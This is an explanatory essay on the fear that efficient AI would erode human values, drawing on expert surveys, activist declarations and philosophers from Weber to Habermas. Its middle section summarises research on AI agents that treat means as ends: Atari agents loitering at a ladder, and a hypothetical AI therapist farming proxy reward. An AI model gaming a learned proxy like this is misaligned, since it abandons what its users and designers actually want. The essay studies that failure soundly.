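# Would efficient machines strip away what makes people human?

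## The fear, stated as an argument

Many people who expect machines to become more intelligent than humans also expect those machines, or the companies and states that run them, to reorganise life for efficiency and in the process remove much of what makes it worth living. The idea has a long history in philosophy and science fiction. Since 2025 it has also appeared in expert surveys and American politics, but seldom as a complete argument that anyone could check step by step.

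In early 2025 about 300 technology experts told Elon University, in North Carolina, what they thought being human would be like in 2035. One of them, the futures consultant Tracey Follows, predicted that AI would automate most people's acts of kindness, emotional support and caregiving, according to the university's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human*. Suppose Follows is right, and a woman's software agent telephones her elderly father every evening at seven. It asks about his knee, remembers his neighbour's name and orders his prescriptions. He gets more calls than he used to, and his daughter has her evenings free. Any record a care service kept would show that both had gained, but it is hard to say where it would show that she no longer thinks about him at seven o'clock.

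### Machines, objectives and what people value

The *singularity* is the hypothesised point after which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and drives change faster than people can follow. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, made the word singularity popular with a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, in which he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. (The fear does not strictly need an explosion. Machines whose arrangements people can no longer check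 or reverse would be enough.)

An *optimising system* searches for the arrangement of the world that maximises some quantity, called its *objective*. A program that draws up a hospital rota to fill as many shifts as possible is a simple example. Its designers care about patients, and they use filled shifts as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users actually want. Relying on a proxy is one way alignment can fail, because the program may fill every shift with exhausted nurses.

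A *human-valued property* is a feature of life that people value for its own sake, such as friendship, play, consciousness or self-direction. Thinking may be another. Bromwich (2026), in *Do You Want a Human World?*, denies that anyone can reduce thinking to a utilitarian function. He argues that two friends who know the same fact know the same thing, but when both think about friendship, something different happens in each mind. *Value loss* occurs when human-valued properties shrink or disappear, whether or not anyone is left who minds.

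### Efficient at what?

Efficiency is the amount of a chosen output obtained per unit of a chosen input, so the word has no meaning until someone has chosen both. For example, one carer in a care home might have eight hours to help residents with their meals, and two ways to do it.

| | Residents helped in 8 hours | Talk with each resident | Meals per hour | Minutes of talk per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
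| Quick round | 40 | 2 minutes | 5 | 10 |
| Slow round | 16 | 25 minutes | 2 | 50 |

A manager who counts meals correctly calculates that the quick round is two and a half times as efficient as the slow one, while a resident's son who counts conversation correctly calculates that the slow round is five times as efficient as the quick one.

A planner can count both meals and conversation, but then she has to decide how much one is worth relative to the other. Let a meal be worth 1 and a minute of talk be worth *w*. The quick round scores 40 + 80*w* and the slow round 16 + 400*w*, so the slow round scores higher once *w* is above 0.075, which means a meal is worth less than about thirteen minutes of talk. The timetable doesn't determine *w*. Whoever sets the objective chooses it, and a planner who never thinks about conversation has in effect set it at zero.

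The worry has to be that the machines will pursue an output that leaves out things people value or gives them too little weight. Efficiency alone is not grounds for complaint, since a world that was very efficient at producing friendship might suit most people well.

### The five premises

Put so that a critic can deny any step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Powerful systems will decide the arrangement of resources, human bodies and minds among them.
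2. Those systems, or the process that selects them, will push for some output.
3. Much of what people value is not the most efficient way to get that output.
4. The systems, or the process, will remove or alter whatever is inefficient and unprotected.
5. That change is a loss.

The opening premise covers more than a robot takeover. A government that hands its budget to software and stops checking the results brings it closer to being true. Bodies and minds are resources in the sense that they use food, energy and space, and do work.

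"Some output" in premise 2 is deliberately vague. It might be profit, territory, votes or something a programmer typed in carelessly. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought the search for efficient methods could itself become the aim. No one has to want the output. A market that bankrupts slow firms favours speed even if every owner would prefer a slower pace.

Premise 3 can be true even though friendship, play and the rest are plainly useful. Friends find each other jobs, and play teaches children. The premise requires only that there be a cheaper way to get the same output. Horses were good at pulling ploughs, but farmers replaced them once tractors did it for less.

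There are still many horses, though, because people like riding them and will pay to keep them. The word "unprotected" in premise 4 has to exclude cases like this. A human-valued property might be protected because the objective includes it, because a law forbids its removal, or because somebody with enough resources chooses to preserve it. The forecaster Paul Saffo, another of the experts Elon University quoted, imagined a multi-trillion-dollar corporation that employs no humans "except legally-required executives and board". The law protects those few jobs. An optimist can accept nearly everything else in the argument and still reject its conclusion by naming the protection and showing that it would hold against systems more capable than the people who set it up.

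Premises 1 to 4 together make a forecast, and the last premise judges the result to be a loss. Someone could accept the forecast and see nothing wrong with it, reasoning that the people or machines who come afterwards will be content with what they have. Calling the result a loss requires explaining what was good about the thing that disappeared. In the case of the daughter and the telephone calls, that means giving a reason to think that her remembering her father mattered, beyond his hearing a friendly voice.

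### Three routes to the same place

People who share the fear often have quite different events in mind. The care home again makes the differences easy to see.

In one version, a single machine has the wrong objective. For example, a country might put all its care homes under one system whose designers use meals per hour as a proxy for good care. The system speeds up the meal rounds, then keeps finding ways to make them faster. This is a failure of alignment that better designers could in principle have prevented, and the crucial moment is before they hand over control.

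Competition among many agents could produce the same result without any such blunder. Suppose a hundred firms run homes, and every manager would prefer the slow round, which takes two and a half times as much labour per meal. If families choose by price, the firms that keep the slow round lose customers to the firms that drop it, and after some years only the quick round remains, though everyone involved regrets it. Perfectly aligned machines would not help much, because each would be doing what its owner asked, which was to keep the firm in business. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out evolutionary scenarios in which this kind of competition leads even to the loss of consciousness.

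People may also adapt themselves. David Vivancos, in the same set of predictions from Elon University, foresaw a "stark choice" between remaining "classic humans", who rely on their biological faculties, and using technology to enhance or replace some of those faculties, perhaps surrendering some human traits to machines. Adaptation can also be much less dramatic. A carer whose employer scores her on meals per hour may come to think a good day is one with a high score, a change that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. Nobody forces this change on her, and she may consent to each step, so it is harder to say who did wrong or when somebody should have objected.

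The routes can also combine. Competition gives people a motive to adapt, and a society that has already adapted to a proxy is likely to build that proxy into its machines. Still, each route needs its own evidence. Evidence that a chatbot games its test scores is relevant to the wrong-objective route but has little to do with whether markets would drive out conversation.

### Two neighbouring fears

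The fear of extinction is that AI will kill everyone. That would be the most complete loss of value, since it would also end friendship and play. But the argument above could still hold if ten billion people were living long, healthy lives, and a safeguard that guaranteed only survival would not prevent that loss of value.

The fear that AI will strip away what makes people human overlaps with the fear that it will take their jobs, because work gives many people purpose and company. But either could happen without the other. Someone with a good income and no job may have more time for everything she values, while a society with full employment may let software make every decision about how people work and with whom. People who lose their wages can be given another income, but it is much less clear what could replace self-direction.

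### Who voices the fear

Public statements tend to run these worries together, and it takes some care to say which of them a given speaker has in mind.

The declared subject of the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo signed the letter on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the condition of industrial workers. The Vatican released the new letter on 25 May. The anniversary links the letter to the Church's teaching on labour, but the concern stated in its title is much broader than people's jobs. A reader can share that concern without accepting the five premises. Someone may think that AI endangers human dignity through surveillance or the conduct of its owners, for example, and have no view about optimisation.

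The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit advocacy group, organised the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. Several hundred people came, according to a New York Times count cited in *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The day before, *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) listed speakers including union leaders, actors, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and a mother whose son had died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot. Most of the speeches that made the news were about other, related fears about AI. Senator Bernie Sanders told the audience that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and asked President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Stan reports that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, wanted executive action to slow AI down.

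The movement's written principles come closer. The institute issued 33 of them in March 2026, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026), and the organisations that endorse *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) range from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to the Congress of Christian Leaders. The preamble in Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute drafted for a meeting in New Orleans that January, warns of a "race to replace" in which companies replace humans as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decision-making roles. It adds that an influential fringe wants to alter or replace humanity itself. Two of the draft principles are that AI should not supplant family, friendship, faith communities and local connections, and that AI systems should not enfeeble their users.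 This is recognisably the competition route, with a brief mention of redesigning people. However, the draft does not use the word efficiency, and it blames companies and the power they are gathering, without claiming that any capable optimiser would do the same.

Becca Rothfeld, who covered the Assembly for The New Yorker, met people with a purer form of the fear. Nonalgorithmic's *Can AI amplify the human life we want to protect?* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, reports that they worried about what AI might diminish even if it worked as intended, and kept asking what education, creative work and human relationships are for. Owen Yingling, a philosophy student in Chicago, told Rothfeld that his parents love AI because they "have already become the person that they are", while his own generation has not yet. Rothfeld herself warned of a life in which the hours AI saves are spent only on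 using more AI, which she called "a kind of Ponzi scheme that bottoms out in nothing". This is close to the point about the care home. Saved time is an input, and if people use it only to save more time, it never produces anything that anybody chose. Bihorac is more hopeful. She compares AI with the library she read in as a girl, where other minds gave her more to think about, and she wants to know how to tell an exchange that enlarges a person from one that merely flatters her.

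The fullest set of numbers comes from *Being Human in 2035*, a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. The center sent its questions to more than 2,000 experts between 27 December 2024 and 1 February 2025. It invited experts identified in its earlier studies, added more than 1,000 names in the last months of 2024, and let invitees share the link. 301 people answered at least some of the questions and 191 wrote essays. Each multiple-choice question drew about 250 to 260 answers. The center calls the survey nonscientific because the sample was not random. People with strong views about AI and humanity may well have been more likely to reply, and the percentages describe the respondents, not experts in general.

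The center asked respondents whether AI would change "the essence of being human" over the next decade. Half expected changes for better and worse about equally, 23% expected changes mostly for the worse, and 16% mostly for the better. Another 6% expected little or no change, and 5% did not know. Most respondents (61%) chose one of the top two answers for the size of the change, "deep and meaningful" or "fundamental, revolutionary". The center then asked about twelve traits one at a time.

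| Trait | More negative than positive | More positive than negative | About equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking deeply about complex concepts | 50% | 21% | 21% |
| Social and emotional intelligence | 50% | 14% | 19% |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 48% | 16% | 22% |
| Trust in shared values and norms | 48% | 10% | 24% |
| Mental well-being | 45% | 14% | 28% |
| Empathy and moral judgment | 45% | 12% | 25% |
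| Individual agency | 44% | 29% | 16% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 39% | 18% | 24% |
| Thinking about one's own thinking | 36% | 27% | 20% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29% | 42% | 23% |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 30% | 39% | 25% |

In *Experts' views on being human in 2035*, a summary page from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, experts who predicted mainly negative change were the largest group for nine traits. The page overstates this by calling them "most" of the experts, since no figure in the table is above 50%.

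The experts' reasons are more useful here than the percentages. On social and emotional intelligence, some wondered why anyone would do the constant work of keeping up a relationship with another person when a perfectly attuned machine that needs nothing is available. This is an efficiency argument, in which the machine provides the same companionship for less effort. It treats companionship as the output and leaves out whatever the effort was worth. On agency, many thought that AI tools would make people believe their lives were improving while steering their decisions to suit somebody else. Nearly all of these reasons concern how people will adapt, within ten years, to tools they use every day. The center did not ask about machines beyond human intelligence, so its figures cannot show what such machines would do.

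The American public is gloomier than the experts. In July 2025 the polling firm SSRS asked 1,005 US adults about the same twelve traits. Unlike the expert survey, this one was probability-based, so its results can be generalized to US adults, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. SSRS's *public views on being human in 2035* reports that respondents expected more harm than good on every trait. Elon University's *Poll* reports that the gaps between the public and the experts were widest on curiosity, creativity, decision-making and thinking about one's own thinking. The center went back to its experts for a further study. In *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) report that these experts called for radical change across institutions and social structures because they expect AI to be significantly more influential within ten years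 or less.

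## Whether efficiency can become an end in itself

An order to be efficient is empty until someone names an output. So it makes little sense, taken literally, to talk as if efficiency were itself the output in premise 2, the thing that powerful systems will push for, as people who fear an efficient future often do. Yet several thinkers of the last century believed that the search for better means no longer served any end, and they were not simply confused about the word "efficiency".

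The German sociologist Max Weber supplied much of the vocabulary for this question. *Economy and Society*, published after he died in 1920, describes two kinds of rational action. A person acts with *instrumental rationality* when she works out which means will best achieve her ends, taking drawbacks and side effects into account. She acts with *value rationality* when she does something because she believes the act itself is right or worthwhile, whatever the result. A daughter who phones her father so that he gets his prescriptions is acting instrumentally, and a software agent may well do the job better. If she calls because she thinks a daughter should, the software can't do it for her.

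Work done as a means to something else can look identical to work done for its own sake. Weber notes in *Definition of Sociology* that a man chopping wood may be working for a wage, stocking up on firewood, enjoying himself or working off a fit of rage. A chainsaw would help the man who needs the wage or the firewood, but it would spoil the chopping for the man who enjoys it. Weber thought that people can understand a machine only through its relation to human action, as a means or as an end. If he was right, nobody can tell from a machine alone whether it is efficient.

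Weber nevertheless expected calculation and control to spread through modern life until people found themselves in what his English translator called an "iron cage". This is possible because a clerk can follow an efficient procedure perfectly without sharing or even knowing its purpose, and an office of such clerks may keep improving the procedure long after anyone last asked what it was for.

### From the best method to the compulsory one

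Jacques Ellul made this into a general theory of modern society in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. The book is about *technique*, his term for all the methods, in every field of human activity, that people have reached by reasoning and that are the most efficient at the current stage of development. Machines are only one part of technique, which also includes filing systems, training schedules for runners and scripts for telephone sales.

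No Tech Magazine's *Characteristics of Modern Technique (1)* (2010) reprints Ellul's account of how a method becomes compulsory. People measure and calculate until they have a method that satisfies reason and, in practice, proves plainly more efficient than every earlier or competing one. Ellul held that the movement then becomes "self-directing", a process he named *automatism*. In his view, once everyone knows which method is best, there is nothing left to choose. He gave the example of surgery, where an operation that surgeons could not formerly perform and now can "is not an object of choice".

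The example is half right. A ninety-year-old patient can refuse a new hip, but her surgeon has much less freedom. If she accepts, he can't use the 1970 method just because he likes it. The end, a working hip, is settled, and everyone in the profession can see which method achieves it better, so any other method looks like a mistake. Under those conditions a method does become compulsory, even if nobody values efficiency for its own sake. The patient can still refuse because her ends aren't settled. She may care more about a quiet summer at home than about walking without a stick.

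Ellul's steps therefore cannot start until someone has chosen an end. In the care home, the quick meal round is "the one best way" only for a manager who has already decided to judge the work by counting meals.

### Everything as stock

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, the German philosopher Martin Heidegger believed that modern technology changes what people take things to be. People come to see nature as a supplier of energy to extract and store, and they always drive towards "the maximum yield at the minimum expense". He accepted that technology is correctly defined as a means to human ends, but he thought that asking about ends missed this deeper problem.

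Heidegger points out that an old windmill turns when the wind blows but stores no energy. A wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine for hundreds of years and left it a river, whereas a hydroelectric plant makes the river a supplier of water power. Even as part of the landscape, he says, the Rhine is there for the holiday industry to show to tour groups. He calls things that matter only because they are available for use *Bestand*, which his translator renders as "standing-reserve". An airliner waiting on a runway is standing-reserve because all that matters about it is that it can take off.

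Heidegger describes people in the same way, citing talk of "human resources" and of the supply of patients for a clinic. He also describes a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather did but now works, whether he knows it or not, for an industry that needs cellulose for paper. The paper goes to newspapers and magazines, which shape public opinion. Each step serves the next, and Heidegger names no final step that anyone wants for its own sake. Becca Rothfeld has a similar worry about people who save hours with AI only to spend them on more AI.

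Heidegger thought that people could never become mere standing-reserve, because they do the ordering. He also denied that technology is a fate that compels anyone. He feared that people would lose every other way of seeing the world, and Plunkett (2024) identifies this totalizing claim as central to his critique. Taken strictly, the claim looks false. An engineer who calculates the flow of the Rhine on Friday may swim in it on Sunday, and Heidegger expected his readers to feel the difference between the dam and Hölderlin's hymn to the river. A weaker claim, that the habit of treating things as stock spreads from one part of life to others, could well be true, but Heidegger's essay offers no way to find out how far it has spread. His reason for exempting people is also less comforting than it looks, because it depends on people doing the ordering, and premise 1 is that they will stop.

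### Whose ends a design serves

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *Democratic Rationalization*, replies to Weber, Ellul and Heidegger together. He argues that technical problems usually have several workable solutions, and that people with particular interests choose among them. On this view, anyone who says that technology requires some arrangement is hiding that choice and the people whose ends the arrangement serves.

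He takes one case from the sociologists Pinch and Bijker. The early bicycle was two devices. Sportsmen rode a machine with a high front wheel, which they then needed for speed, while people who wanted transport preferred equal wheels, which were safer and less exciting. A racer and a commuter could both have been right even if they disagreed about which bicycle was more efficient. The high-wheeler looks like a clumsy early version today only because the equal-wheeled safety bicycle won and received all the later improvements.

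In the English debate over the Factory Bill of 1844, factory owners treated child workers as a requirement of the machinery, and thought it inefficient to use adults for tasks that children did as well or better. Their spokesman, Sir J. Graham, warned that shorter hours for women and children would upset the depreciation cycle of the machines and be "fatal" in the race with foreign competitors. The regulators eventually prevailed, and the predicted disaster did not happen. Children became pupils and later entered the labour market with more skill and discipline, which machine designers soon took for granted. Chopra (2012), in *Environmental ‘Luddism’ and Feenberg Contra Technological Determinism*, describes a Lewis Hine photograph, which Feenberg uses elsewhere, of a ten-year-old girl at a cotton mill. The machines there suited operators four feet tall, and their design changed when the child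 labour law changed.

Feenberg's third case is the American steamboat, whose boilers often exploded. Philadelphia consulted experts about safer designs in 1816, the Franklin Institute sent Congress detailed recommendations in 1837, and Congress passed effective laws in 1852. Steamboat accidents killed 5,000 people in the meantime. The owners complained about the cost of safer boilers and pointed out that passengers kept buying tickets. Once the law required thicker walls and safety valves, the accident rate fell dramatically. Feenberg calls the social decisions that engineers write into a design its *technical code*. Once a code is settled, people look for efficiency within it and no longer count thicker boiler walls as a cost of preventing explosions.

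Feenberg is harder on Heidegger, whose theory he considers too abstract to distinguish electricity from atom bombs. He quotes a 1949 lecture in which Heidegger called mechanised agriculture "in essence the same" as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. A theory that equates the two can't help anyone make practical decisions about technology, such as where to put a dam.

The historical cases refute the idea that efficiency dictates a single course, but they also show that correction can be slow and late. Correction took thirty-six years for boilers, and Feenberg observes in *Critical Constructivism* that the public almost always intervenes after a technology is in use. Legislators and engineers could take that long with boilers because they could still understand and inspect a boiler of 1850. The singularity is by definition a period when technology changes too fast for that kind of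 scrutiny.

### Ellul's answer

Ellul could grant every one of these cases. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* recounts a conference where participants disputed an essay by Ellul, who was absent. Some participants wanted reason to take control of technology. Ellul held that people might govern individual technologies, but that technique as a whole had outgrown their control. The boiler law does little to refute this view, since experts studied the problem, tested designs and issued standards, which is more technique. Feenberg's account of child labour even supports it. Regulation led to more intensive factory work, and the schooled children made better workers, so Ellul could say that the reform lasted because it was profitable.

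If every methodical reform counts as more technique, no event could count against Ellul's theory. A fairer test is whether societies ever knowingly keep a less productive arrangement for the sake of something else, and they do. German law, for example, keeps most shops closed on Sundays. But German shops compete mostly with other German shops, which also have to close, whereas Graham's mill owners had foreign rivals whom Parliament could not regulate. The compulsion Ellul describes seems strongest when competitors are not bound by the same laws, so his claim is about competition more than about machines.

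The Soviet Union is an awkward case for Feenberg, because communist factories had quite different official ends from capitalist ones but ended up with much the same control from above. He argues that the Soviets adopted the habits of control along with Western technology and management methods. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why they adopted the technology and methods in the first place. Ellul would presumably answer that nothing else available worked as well.

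Feenberg also describes an organisation whose end has almost disappeared. He argues that the owners of a capitalist firm ask its managers only for financial success, so the firm's policy repeats the norm of efficiency and the managers can concentrate on making operations run smoothly. Customers care about the goods, but for the firm these are a by-product. The firm does produce money, but money is the clearest example of something people want for what it will get them. Efficiency cannot be an end, so the fear seems better stated as a worry that a means can replace the end it was for, and that a system can then become extremely efficient at producing more of the means.

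### A means in place of an end

A *terminal goal* is something a person wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something she wants because it leads to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, explain the difference with Alice, whose AI assistant learns what she likes by watching her choices. Alice passes over the ice cream and takes vegetables. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case eating them is a terminal goal and the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream. Her choice is the same either way. To find out, the assistant would have to know what she would do if she could be just as healthy without the vegetables. (Many goals, friendship among them, are of both kinds.)

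Marklund and colleagues built a very small model to show how much damage confusing the two can do. An agent is always in one of three states, and at each step it chooses to move or stay. Its reward depends on its state, and the designers want the highest average reward over the long run.

| State | True reward | If the agent chooses "move" | If it chooses "stay" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
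| Instrumental goal | −1 | Goes to the terminal goal | Remains |
| Terminal goal | *M*, a large number | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

A woman whose best friend lives far away has to take a crowded train to spend an evening with her friend. In this example, ordinary days are the common state, the train is the instrumental goal, and the evening is the terminal goal. On any given day, a trip is possible with only a small probability, ε. The best policy is to take every trip, and the worst is to board the train and never get off, which earns −1 at every step. Marklund and colleagues call a policy with an average reward of −1 *severely misaligned* because no policy can do worse.

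Designers seldom know the true reward, which the paper writes as *r*. They give the agent a proxy, *r̂*. The paper also uses the *value* of a state, *V\**, which measures how much better than average things will go from there on if the agent acts as well as possible. The train is unpleasant but has a high value, because the friend is at the other end. A proxy *conflates* reward and value if, apart from a change of scale and starting point, it is a blend of the two:

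*c r̂* + *k* = (1 − *β*) *r* + *β V\**

Here *c* is any positive number and *k* is any number. Neither affects which policy scores best. The degree of conflation, *β*, is above 0 and at most 1. At *β* = 1, the proxy completely replaces reward with value.

Suppose *M* is 20 and the designers wrongly give the instrumental goal a reward of 1, leaving the other rewards correct. A round trip then earns 0 + 1 + 20 = 21 in proxy reward. The agent takes 1/ε steps on average to leave the common state and two more to complete the trip. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns 1 at every step, so staying earns more per step if the round trip takes more than 21 steps on average, which happens when ε is below 1/19.

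| ε | Average round trip | Proxy reward per step, going round | Proxy reward per step, staying | What the agent does | True reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/15 | 17 steps | 1.24 | 1 | Goes round | 1.12 |
| 1/25 | 27 steps | 0.78 | 1 | Stays at the instrumental goal | −1 |
| 1/100 | 102 steps | 0.21 | 1 | Stays at the instrumental goal | −1 |

Every row uses the same faulty proxy. The agent rides the train forever when trips are rare, but the proxy does no harm when they are fairly common.

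The mistake is also small by the paper's measure. With ε at 1/100 and the common state's value at zero, the instrumental goal has a value of about 18.6 and the terminal goal about 19.8. Because the instrumental goal's value is so high, mixing in a little of it raises the proxy a lot. The mistaken reward of 1 corresponds to a *β* of about 0.10, and a *β* just over 0.06 would be enough to keep the agent on the train.

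Theorem 1 generalises this to any minimum degree of conflation, however slight. If *M* is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy earns a true average of −1. The proof works when ε is less than a third of the minimum degree and *M* is more than nine divided by its square. For a minimum of 0.10, that means an ε below 1/30 and an *M* above 900, although in the example an *M* of 20 can be enough. Slight conflation is not always disastrous, since with *M* at 20 and ε at 1/100, a *β* of 0.05 leaves the agent visiting her friend as before.

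### How an algorithm learns the wrong goal

A designer could avoid the problem by rewarding only the terminal goal, but people often can't write down what they want, so developers infer it from choices. Marklund and colleagues examine a common approach in which a person compares two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. The algorithm then looks for the reward function that best explains many such picks, assuming that people choose the stretch with more reward.

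People also look ahead when they choose. If the woman compares a clip that ends on the train with one that ends on her sofa, she may well pick the train because she knows where it is going. An algorithm that ignores what comes after the clip will mistakenly infer that she likes trains.

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which this error is total. Suppose each pair of clips begins in the same state and lasts a single step. The reward in the starting state cancels, so the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two end states. The algorithm can explain that choice only by a difference in reward, so with unlimited data it fits best when the learned differences in reward equal the differences in value. If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states, the learned reward is the value plus a constant, and *β* is 1.

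In the three-state model, severe misalignment occurs for any ε between 0 and 1, provided *M* is above a threshold that is barely more than 1 when ε is small. This result, Theorem 3, assumes that people judge the value of each state correctly, so the algorithm will learn to keep the woman on the train even if she understands her situation perfectly and chooses sensibly every time. Longer clips contain more of the actual rewards, so the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value, but Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment there too.

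### Ladders, therapists and play

Marklund and colleagues argue that an environment is prone to this failure when it has some high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often, and other high-value states that it can visit often but whose own reward is well below average. Much of what people care about seems to fit this description. For example, nobody can have a reunion with an old friend every day, but it is easy to send another message about arranging one.

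The best evidence outside the model comes from video games. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Finishing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect the final reward only once. But it can stand at the top of the ladder indefinitely, and the trained agent did. In *Private Eye* another agent paced left and right below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him. Sometimes it jumped and missed, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a separate fault, a learned reward for almost catching him.

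Marklund and colleagues give a hypothetical example from ordinary life. A therapist treating obsessive hand-washing may first ask a patient to hold off for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI therapist with a reward function learned from professional transcripts might get proxy reward for each short abstention. It gets no more reward once a cured patient leaves, so its best policy could be to repeat the same one-minute success over and over. They admit that a decent company would notice and fix this, but suspect that the system might then pursue some other intermediate goal.

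Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem for later work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. The failure is also avoidable. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how designers can reward progress without changing which policy is best. Future systems may also get better at separating what people want from what they think will lead to it, though Marklund and colleagues doubt that the separation can be perfect.

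The model shows that a means can displace its end even though nobody wanted that, and it gives conditions for when this happens, which Ellul and Heidegger never did. This can happen without a power-maximiser, which values resources for their own sake from the outset, and without a person who has come to care about her score, as in value capture. It can also happen when the designers haven't forgotten anything people value, since the proxy includes the friend at her full reward of 20 and the agent still never visits her.

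Evolution may have done something similar to people. Marklund and colleagues mention that biologists often explain the desire for play this way. Play contributes only indirectly to genetic fitness, yet people seem to have a built-in desire for it. If only fitness mattered, someone who plays chess all weekend would be pursuing a means that no longer serves its end. Hardly anyone would give up chess on hearing this, so a means becoming an end doesn't by itself show that anything valuable has been lost.

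## What would be lost, and whether contented people could have lost it

Anyone who defends premise 5, that the change would be a loss, has to name what would be lost. People who talk about "what makes us human" may mean any of four things.

"What makes people human" may mean the traits typical of the species, such as sleeping at night, growing wisdom teeth and dying before 120. Many of these, wisdom teeth included, could disappear without anyone minding. The American bioethicist Leon Kass wants "particular regard and respect" for the nature humans happen to have. He suggests that trying to turn a man into more than a man might dehumanise him, as turning him into a cockroach certainly would. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, replies that nature also gives people malaria and dementia, and that human nature has led to murder, rape and torture, so a trait isn't worth keeping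 just because it is typical.

Or they may mean the capacities that give a being *moral status*, so that it matters for its own sake how others treat it. Philosophers dispute the list, but it usually includes consciousness. Imagine a treatment after which a man talks, works and jokes exactly as before but no longer experiences anything. If anything counts as a loss, this does, even though his colleagues would notice nothing. Bostrom has worried that whole societies could end up like this. Adding capacities is different from losing them. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama fears that enhanced people would deprive ordinary people of their equal standing, but Bostrom points out that Western societies extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property, and this did not reduce anyone else's.

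Third, people might lose activities and experiences that they value for their own sake. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines that people lose the capacity for sexual pleasure but become better able to enjoy intellectual pleasure. He thinks the loss would be regrettable in itself, even if everyone felt better overall. Someone who disagrees has to hold that different kinds of pleasure are amounts of one thing, so that a large enough gain in intellectual pleasure makes up for any loss of sexual pleasure.

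Finally, people could lose authorship of their own lives. Suppose software chose a woman's degree, flat and husband, and each time chose better than she would have. She is still conscious, has friends and plays tennis. If she could have overruled the software and sometimes did, she may have lost very little. But if she no longer knows how to choose a flat, or what she would want from one, she has lost something that her friends may not notice and that a law protecting the human genome would not protect.

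### Lewis and the power to shape descendants

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and novelist, worried less about any particular alteration to people than about the power of those who make it. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argues that what people call man's power over nature is always a power that some people have over others, including everyone born later. A generation that could breed and educate its descendants to be whatever it liked would make them weaker than itself. It might leave its descendants wonderful machines, but it would already have decided how they would use them.

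Parents and teachers have always tried to shape children, mostly without much success. Lewis was thankful for their failures, and gave the example of John Locke, who wanted children to have leaky shoes and no turn for poetry. Lewis expected that in future the methods would work, and that the people using them, whom he called the Conditioners, would answer to no standard above themselves. Older teachers passed on a common morality that bound them too, which he called the *Tao*. The Conditioners would see the *Tao* as one more natural process they could control.

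Lewis's conditioners would have to decide what kind of conscience to give everybody else. They couldn't appeal to duty, because they are deciding whether people should go on feeling any. They couldn't appeal to the survival of the species, because they are also deciding whether people should care about posterity. Since every value they might use is itself up for decision, they can only follow their impulses, which depend on heredity, digestion and the weather. Lewis concludes that when people conquer human nature, nature will have conquered them. He adds that the conditioned need not be unhappy, though in his view they would be artefacts and no longer men.

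This regress is weaker than it looks, because people revise some of their values while relying on the rest. A committee wondering whether to make future people less jealous can rely on its concern for their happiness and examine that concern later. Lewis would answer that such a committee is still inside the *Tao*. Perhaps it is, but then his warning applies only to people who have discarded all their values at once, and there may never be any. He also assumes that a motive loses its authority once somebody knows how to switch it off, but a mother who reads about the hormones behind her love for her baby doesn't usually love him less.

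These objections don't refute the point about power, which the philosopher Hans Jonas later described as "the future bondage of the living to the dead". Bostrom replies to Jonas that our descendants will presumably have better technology than we do, so if they would rather be less intelligent or die younger, they will be able to arrange it. That is a good answer for intelligence and health, but it fails for changes to what people want, because descendants whose ancestors had removed a wish might have no reason to restore it, even if they could.

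### Habermas and the unanswerable parent

Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, was writing about parents who choose their children's genes, but much of his argument applies to anyone who designs another person. Without claiming that nature is sacred, he argues that to see herself as the author of her life, a person has to distinguish what she does from what happens to her, and that her own body is her fixed point in doing so. He thinks this may require her life to have begun with something that no other person controlled.

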